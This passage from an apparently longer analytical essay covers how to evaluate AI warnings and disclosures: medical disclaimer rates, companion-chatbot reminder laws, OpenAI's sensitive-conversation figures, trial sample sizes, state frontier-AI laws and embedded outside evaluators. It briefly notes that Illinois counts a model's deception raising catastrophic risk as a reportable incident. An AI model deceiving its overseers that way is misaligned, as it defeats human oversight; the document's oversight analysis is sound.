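| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies differs from year to year, which could account for some of the decline. But the share also fell within both OpenAI's and Google's models, so the decline for written questions looks real. OpenAI's share went from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

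The evidence on medical images is less consistent. Sharma and colleagues report that when they asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But in their 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, while the other three models gave almost none. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, not 1.05%, so disclaimers on images seem to have roughly halved, and nearly all that remained came from one company's model.

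This study measured how often a warning appeared. It included no patients, so it cannot show whether the warning's disappearance led anyone to delay treatment or trust a wrong answer. Comparing patients who used older and newer models would not show this either, because the models that gave fewer disclaimers also tended to interpret the images more accurately. The researchers sent their questions directly to the models, so they could not record any fixed notice that an app displays around the chat.

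Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Bo and colleagues suggest that showing disclaimers only where errors are especially common might keep people from ignoring them. These proposals conflict for routine questions that a model usually gets right. Disclaimers on those answers are rarely needed and may teach users to skip them when an answer is wrong.

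### Reminding people that a companion is not human

Companion chatbots can act as a friend or partner over many conversations. Twelve American states have passed laws requiring these chatbots to disclose that they are AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

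The New York legislator Alex Bores, who supports reminders, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, rather than a single disclosure.

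Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, think that reminding people a chatbot is not human may be useless or even harmful for some of them. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not support the idea that remembering this prevents attachment. Campos-Castillo said people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them. A reminder could encourage the disclosures that lead to attachment.

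The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* also raises the concern that reminders could distress users who get comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person. The two researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo cites the final message of a young person who had expressed that wish before dying by suicide.

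The argument about attachment is a good reply to people who think reminders work by informing users, but a weaker one to Bores, who accepts that users already have the information. A reminder might still loosen an attachment by interrupting the conversation, as a phone call might. The final message is evidence that a vulnerable user can want to join a chatbot, but it does not show that a reminder prompted the wish. Harm from a well-meant message is plausible, as the anti-drug advertisements showed, but it is as hard to establish as benefit.

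According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo urge researchers to test how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, but they do not report a test themselves. Simply comparing users who received reminders with those who did not would be misleading, as it was with alcohol labels. A reminder that appears after three hours reaches only people who chat for that long, and they are probably more attached or lonelier to begin with.

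### The reminder laws in New York and California

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but they need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day.

California's current rule, set out in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, is narrower. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires operators to remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also tell users of any age that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

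According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's new law will repeal the three-hour rule on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties do not begin until 1 July. The state therefore appears to have a six-month gap with no legal duty to remind children to take breaks. From July, operators that admit children must give them usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to AI, but the law sets no interval. Operators must also determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone.

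In principle the gap could help evaluators, as the end of the American anti-smoking broadcasts did. In practice several things will blur the comparison:

- Companies may keep their reminders running when the duty lapses. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, so it may also adopt the new measures early.
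- New York is a poor comparison group. On 1 January 2027, the day California's reminder rule ends, New York will ban a dozen chatbot features for under-18s, including suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It will also require age checks, as LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes.
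- When reminders return in California, they will arrive with the one-hour session limit. Under the default settings, a child would reach that limit long before a three-hour reminder could appear.

From July 2027, California chatbot operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the count will not show whether anyone contacted those services. A rise could mean that more people were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress, or that more people were using it.

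### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports how the October update changed ChatGPT's answers to people showing signs of serious mental health problems. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad responses with the help of clinicians, then measured how often the model fell short:

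| Subject of the conversation | Undesired responses in live use | Undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable responses in automated tests, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Down 65% | Down 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65% | Down 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | Down about 80% | Down 42% | 50% and 97% |

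The automated tests are fairly strong evidence about the model because an evaluator can give the same difficult conversations to the old and new versions. The old version's answers show how the model would have responded without the update, a comparison that studies of people lack. The figures from live use are weaker evidence because they compare different conversations before and after the update, and the mix of users may have changed.

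The grading also has limits. OpenAI trained the model to follow the same guides that define a good answer, and some clinicians in its network wrote ideal responses while others rated model responses. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They found smaller improvements than the automated tests did, although they compared the new model with a different predecessor.

None of these figures measures what happened to users. A person in crisis may ignore a good answer, turn to another chatbot, or have been about to call a friend anyway. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis use a chatbot and 200 get a bad answer. An update cuts that to 70, a fall of 65%. If 2% of people come to harm after a good answer and 3% after a bad one, the expected number harmed falls from 22 to 20.7, or by 6%. If a bad answer instead triples the risk to 6%, the expected number falls from 28 to 22.8, or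 by 19%. If the answers make no difference to the risk, the expected number does not change.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These shares come closer to measuring an outcome, and it would be useful to know whether the last one fell after the update. But OpenAI published only one estimate of each and warned that later figures may not be comparable.

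Small detection errors matter a lot when a condition is this rare. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Halving the false alarms would reduce the number flagged by almost a third, even if no one's mental health had changed.

The post gives no results for the break reminders, including whether people who saw one stopped chatting. OpenAI later studied a feature intended to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between responses with and without it. This suggests that the feature did little to spoil ordinary use, but the comparison did not measure its benefit to people at risk.

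### Rising use and public concern

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across its products. ChatGPT had over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In an AP-NORC poll published as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. These figures do not establish that people heard the warnings and ignored them.

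These figures cannot support that conclusion, because warnings can slow the growth of a behaviour without reversing it. AI products also improved over the same period, which would have attracted users whatever the public thought of the risks.

The two sources also cover different people, since OpenAI counts users around the world and AP-NORC interviewed adults in the United States. The poll does not show which respondents had seen a warning, or whether those who had seen one used AI less. Worry about the pace of development is also more a view about public policy than a reason to avoid a product. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still want the industry to slow down, because giving up the chatbot would do almost nothing to slow it.

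A warning may not be meant to reduce AI use. A disclaimer that asks people to check an answer succeeds if they check it, and they might then use AI more because they have learned when to trust it. An evaluator who counted users would wrongly conclude that the disclaimer had failed.

To test public disclosures directly, researchers would give a summary of a system card or incident report to randomly chosen people and compare their later use of AI with everyone else's. Neither the user counts nor the poll comes from such an experiment, so they don't show the effect of reading a disclosure.

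Disclosures may also affect people who never read them. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. If public knowledge of his case helped to pass the law, its time limits are partly an effect of that knowledge, which an experiment comparing readers with non-readers would not detect.

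## Planning an evaluation of an AI warning or disclosure

Governments usually put a warning on every pack or bottle at once, so evaluators must find a comparison afterwards. A chatbot company can create the comparison in advance by showing a notice to only a random subset of users. OpenAI published no such test of its break reminders, so the example here is invented. A company plans to show a message that suggests a break after an hour of continuous chat, and wants to know whether the message helps.

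"Helps" is too vague to test. A usable estimand is the difference between the share of existing adult users who are heavy users in the third month after the reminder begins and the share who would have been heavy users that month without it. The company defines a heavy user as someone who chats for more than three hours on at least eight days in the month. It measures use in the third month because people may respond to a new message at first and then learn to ignore it.

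The company adds up each person's chat time over the whole day. Counting how many people close the chat within five minutes of the reminder would be easier, but it would miss those who open another chat ten minutes later. Heavy use is only a rough measure of harm, since one person may chat for four hours to finish a report and be fine, while another reaches a crisis in twenty minutes. The company therefore also surveys a random sample from both groups about sleep and loneliness, and checks whether the reminder itself upsets people.

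The company randomises people rather than conversations, because a reminder on Monday may change what someone does on Tuesday. People who don't get the reminder form the holdout group. The software records when each holdout user would have seen it, so an analyst can compare people who saw a reminder with holdout users who also chatted for an hour.

Before anyone sees the results, the company registers a public plan that names the main outcome, the end date, any subgroups and how it will count people who close their accounts. Fixing the main outcome keeps the company from picking a chance result out of many, and fixing the end date keeps it from checking the results repeatedly until one appears. If an analyst checks the results ten times, at even intervals, and stops at the first significant difference, the false-positive rate is about 19% instead of 5%.

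The company also commits to publishing the result whatever it is. If 40 companies tested useless reminders and published only significant benefits, the public would probably see one success and none of the failures. Suppose that 2.00% of the holdout group and 1.99% of the reminder group are heavy users, with 300,000 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.08 percentage points to a rise of 0.06. This result is useful to a legislator considering compulsory reminders, because it rules out a fall of 0.1 points.

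### How many users the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two shares is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the expected share without the reminder and p₂ is the expected share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall in heavy use from 2.0% to 1.9%:

1. p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.020 × 0.980 = 0.0196
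2. p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.019 × 0.981 = 0.0186
3. The sum is 0.0382, and dividing it by 0.001² gives about 38,200.
4. Multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 300,000 people in each group.

Serious harms are much rarer than heavy use. For a fall from 10 to 8 cases per 100,000 people, the same steps give 0.00018 ÷ 0.00002² = 450,000, and 450,000 × 7.84 is about 3.5 million people in each group. Detecting this reduction of a fifth takes such large groups because even they would have only about 350 and 280 cases. The difference of 70 has a standard error of about 25, so it is 2.8 standard errors from zero, as the formula requires.

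These figures assume that the company finds every case and flags nobody by mistake. Errors in detection raise the numbers quickly:

| What the company detects | Without the reminder, per 100,000 | With it, per 100,000 | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case, with no false alarms | 10 | 8 | 3.5 million |
| Half of the cases, with no false alarms | 5 | 4 | 7.1 million |
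| Every case, plus false alarms for 0.1% of people | 110 | 108 | 43 million |

A service with more than a billion users could run even the largest of these trials, but most companion chatbots have too few users. Hospital admissions and deaths also happen outside the app, so the company may never learn of them.

Several companies could pool their data. They would need to use the same definition of harm, and each would have to randomise its own users. The analyst should compare the holdout group with the other users within each company, then average the differences. Combining all the users first could mislead, because a company with unusually vulnerable users might also have an unusually large holdout group.

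The other solution is to measure something more common that comes before the harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Detecting a fall of a tenth in that share would take about a million people per group. But an intermediate outcome is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm, as the dispute over poisonings and antidepressant warnings showed. A notice might lead people to avoid mentioning suicide to the chatbot while they remain in just as much danger.

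### Is it right to withhold a safety feature?

The objection that a company should not deny users a safety feature for the sake of research is fairly weak for a break reminder. Nobody knows whether the reminder helps, it could annoy or upset people, and no user had it the month before. A company that skips the trial may show everyone a useless message for years and delay better protection because it believes the message works.

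The objection is much stronger for a feature that very likely prevents serious harm. If someone describes a suicide plan, a company should not withhold a crisis line number to test its effect. For less clear cases, an ethics board outside the product team could review the plan, decide whether to include children, and stop the trial early if one group is doing badly.

The company can also keep the holdout group small. If ten million people get the reminder, a holdout group of about 156,000 gives the same power as two groups of 300,000.

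In a staged release, everyone eventually gets the reminder. The company assigns people at random to four waves and switches on the reminder for one wave every two weeks. For six weeks, the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. After that everyone has the reminder, so the company can't use this schedule to answer the original question about the third month. It could do so with longer gaps between waves, but some people would then wait longer.

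A company could instead give everyone a reminder and randomise the version, for example by showing it after one hour or after two. This shows which version works better, but if the results are the same, both versions may work equally well or neither may work. Comparing versions is still useful where the law requires a notice. New York's three-hour rule for companion chatbots prevents an operator from withholding the notice, but the operator could test whether hourly notices work better.

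### What else changes at the same time

Randomisation keeps a new model or a frightening news story from biasing the comparison, but either can still change how well the warning works. A reminder that worked with the old model may have no effect with a new one that people find harder to stop using, so the company should report results separately for the periods before and after a major update.

Without randomisation, evaluators have to separate the reminder's effect from every other change to the product and the people who use it. This is easier if the company keeps the right records from the start:

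| Change | How it could mislead | Record or comparison that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | A new model may hold people's attention longer, or finish their work sooner | The model version for each conversation; people who got the update and the reminder on different dates |
| Age checks | Teenagers leave or move to restricted accounts | The date and result of each check; adults who had passed before the reminder began |
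| New features | Spoken chats may last longer than typed ones | Each person's use of the feature; regions that do not have it yet |
| Prices and usage limits | A lower limit ends long chats without any reminder | A dated list of prices and limits; people whose plan did not change |
| News of harm | People cut back because of a story | Daily counts of news coverage; use of a similar chatbot with no reminder |
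| Lawsuits | The company tightens several safeguards at once | Court filing dates and a dated log of every safety change |
| Less experienced users arrive | The average changes although nobody's behaviour has | Sign-up dates; people who joined before the reminder |
| People move to another service | Leaving looks like taking a break | Surveys or screen-time records that cover all chatbots |

New users can change an average a lot. Suppose a service has a million users, 4% of them heavy users, and another million people join, 1% of them heavy users. The overall share of heavy users drops to 2.5% without anyone chatting less. A company that introduced a reminder in the same period could report that the share of heavy users fell by more than a third.

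Users moving to another service can mislead researchers even in a randomised trial, because the reminder may cause the move. A fall from 2.0% to 1.9% means 100 fewer heavy users per 100,000 people. If the reminder irritates 100 heavy users into taking their long conversations to a rival's chatbot, the company will record the same fall, although nobody has taken a break. Its logs don't measure a person's total use of chatbots, which matters more for health. To measure that, researchers could ask volunteers from both groups to share screen-time records from their phones and computers. A few thousand volunteers would be too few to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in heavy use, but researchers might detect a shift in average hours from one service to another.

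### When the law decides who gets the notice

Legislators rarely assign a legal duty at random, but states often introduce similar duties on different dates. Suppose that heavy use of chatbots rises from 10% to 12% of users in states that require a notice, and from 10% to 14% elsewhere. Difference-in-differences, the method researchers used for Canada's picture warnings, gives:

(12 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −2 percentage points

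Whether this estimate is right depends on what companies do in each state:

| What happens | True effect of the notice | Rise in notice states | Rise elsewhere | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies show the notice only where the law requires it | −2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Every company shows it nationwide | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Companies with half of the users elsewhere show it nationwide | −2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
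| The notice does nothing, but the notice states also get a more cautious model | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| A more engaging model reaches every state | −2 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

Nationwide adoption of the notice hides a real effect because it leaves no comparison group. If the model changes at the same time as the notice, and only in the same states, the evaluator can't separate the two effects. Australia had this problem when it introduced plain packs and larger warnings together. A model change in every state doesn't bias the comparison if it affects all states equally. The evaluator therefore needs a weekly record of which notice and which model each company used in each state.

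States that already have the notice make poor comparisons for states that adopt it later. Suppose a notice lowers heavy use, compared with having no notice, by 1 point in its first six months and by 3 points in its second six months. State A starts in January and State B in July. Between the two halves of the year, heavy use falls by 2 points in A and by 1 point in B. If the evaluator uses A as the comparison, the notice seems to have raised heavy use in B by 1 point. Comparing B only with states that have not started avoids this error.

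### The frontier AI laws as a test case

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main dates and duties are:

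| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

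Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California dates, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the deadline. The final New York text became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York may still add reporting duties, because its financial regulator has the power to do so (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

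These start dates are probably a poor basis for comparing states, because developers publish their frameworks on the web, where Texans can read them as easily as Californians. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models throughout the country. When the Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, the large developers will have been publishing frameworks for California for two years.

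The Illinois audits are more promising, because neither of the other states requires them. An evaluator could compare how well developers keep their published commitments before and after 2028, using developers below the $500 million threshold as the comparison group. The evaluator would have to start collecting evidence in 2027, before the first audit. However, each group may contain only a handful of companies, and small developers differ from large ones in many ways. State laws that require chatbots to show notices suit this method better, because an app can show a notice in one state and not in another.

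### Who is supposed to act on a disclosure?

The people who see a break reminder are the people it is meant to influence. A system card or incident report may have several audiences, and each can respond in a different way. An evaluation should specify at least one audience and one response:

| Who should act | What they might do | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Check answers more carefully | Errors caught by people who read a summary, compared with people randomly assigned not to |
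| Businesses and public bodies that buy AI | Choose another model or add conditions to a contract | Customers lost in the next 90 days, compared with a rival's |
| Investors | Sell shares | The change in share price beyond what the market's movement predicts |
| Regulators | Ask questions, inspect or impose a fine | Inquiries opened and the time to the first action |
| The developer | Fix a fault or delay a release before publishing | Faults found in testing and fixed before release |

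Measuring how buyers respond to an incident report requires a comparison, because customers leave for many reasons. Suppose a developer loses 4% of its business customers in the 90 days before a report and 6% in the 90 days after. If a rival with no incident loses 4% and then 5% over the same periods, the report accounts for about 1 point of the 2-point rise.

Share prices respond quickly, but they are noisy. If a developer's shares normally move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, and they drop by 3% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the unexplained fall is 1.8%. That is weak evidence of a response to the warning if the shares often move by 2% on an ordinary day. Investors may also have known about the risk already, in which case the price would not react even if they took it seriously.

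A disclosure rule's effect on developers could matter more than its effect on readers. California requires developers to describe a model's limitations and the results of risk assessments before release, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A developer who knows that a bad test result will become public may fix the fault first. Readers will then see an unremarkable report and not react, even though the duty to publish has made the model safer. An evaluator could detect this only by comparing internal test results from before and after the duty began.

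Official counts of incidents will not help much at first. California's emergency services office must begin issuing yearly anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and Illinois follows two years later. Counts should be small because the definition of a critical incident is narrow. In Illinois it covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and deception by a model that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a state expects five incidents a year, chance alone would produce a count of three or fewer about 27% of the time. A higher count could mean that developers are noticing and reporting more incidents.

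Outside researchers can't easily obtain the reports behind these totals. California exempts them from public-records requests, according to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, does the same. Even if researchers obtained the reports, they would find little detail. Goodwin lists four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI, an insurance research organisation, lists the same four for New York. None of these items covers what the developer changed afterwards, which an evaluator would most want to know.

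### What outside evaluators can see

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, but on terms that the companies set. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

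Redactions have already limited what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Redactions seem to have caused fewer problems in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models for that report, and METR noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

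OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. Under these terms, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

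Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic also says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

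If the final law kept the earlier text's wording, Illinois auditors will have a legal right from 2028 to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. That right may not cover data on users' health or habits, because the auditors' task is to check compliance with the law's framework requirements.

OpenAI's four announced assessments cover the behaviour of models, the company's tests and its monitoring, but not how users respond to notices. To decide whether a break reminder reduced heavy use, an evaluator needs a table with one row per user, showing the randomly assigned group, sign-up date, state, model version, daily minutes, each time a reminder appeared or would have appeared, and the date of any account closure. Access to a model's training records would not help, and the table need not include any text from users' conversations. The company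 could keep the table on its own servers, run the evaluator's code there and release only the totals, provided that it agrees in advance to let the evaluator publish the main result.
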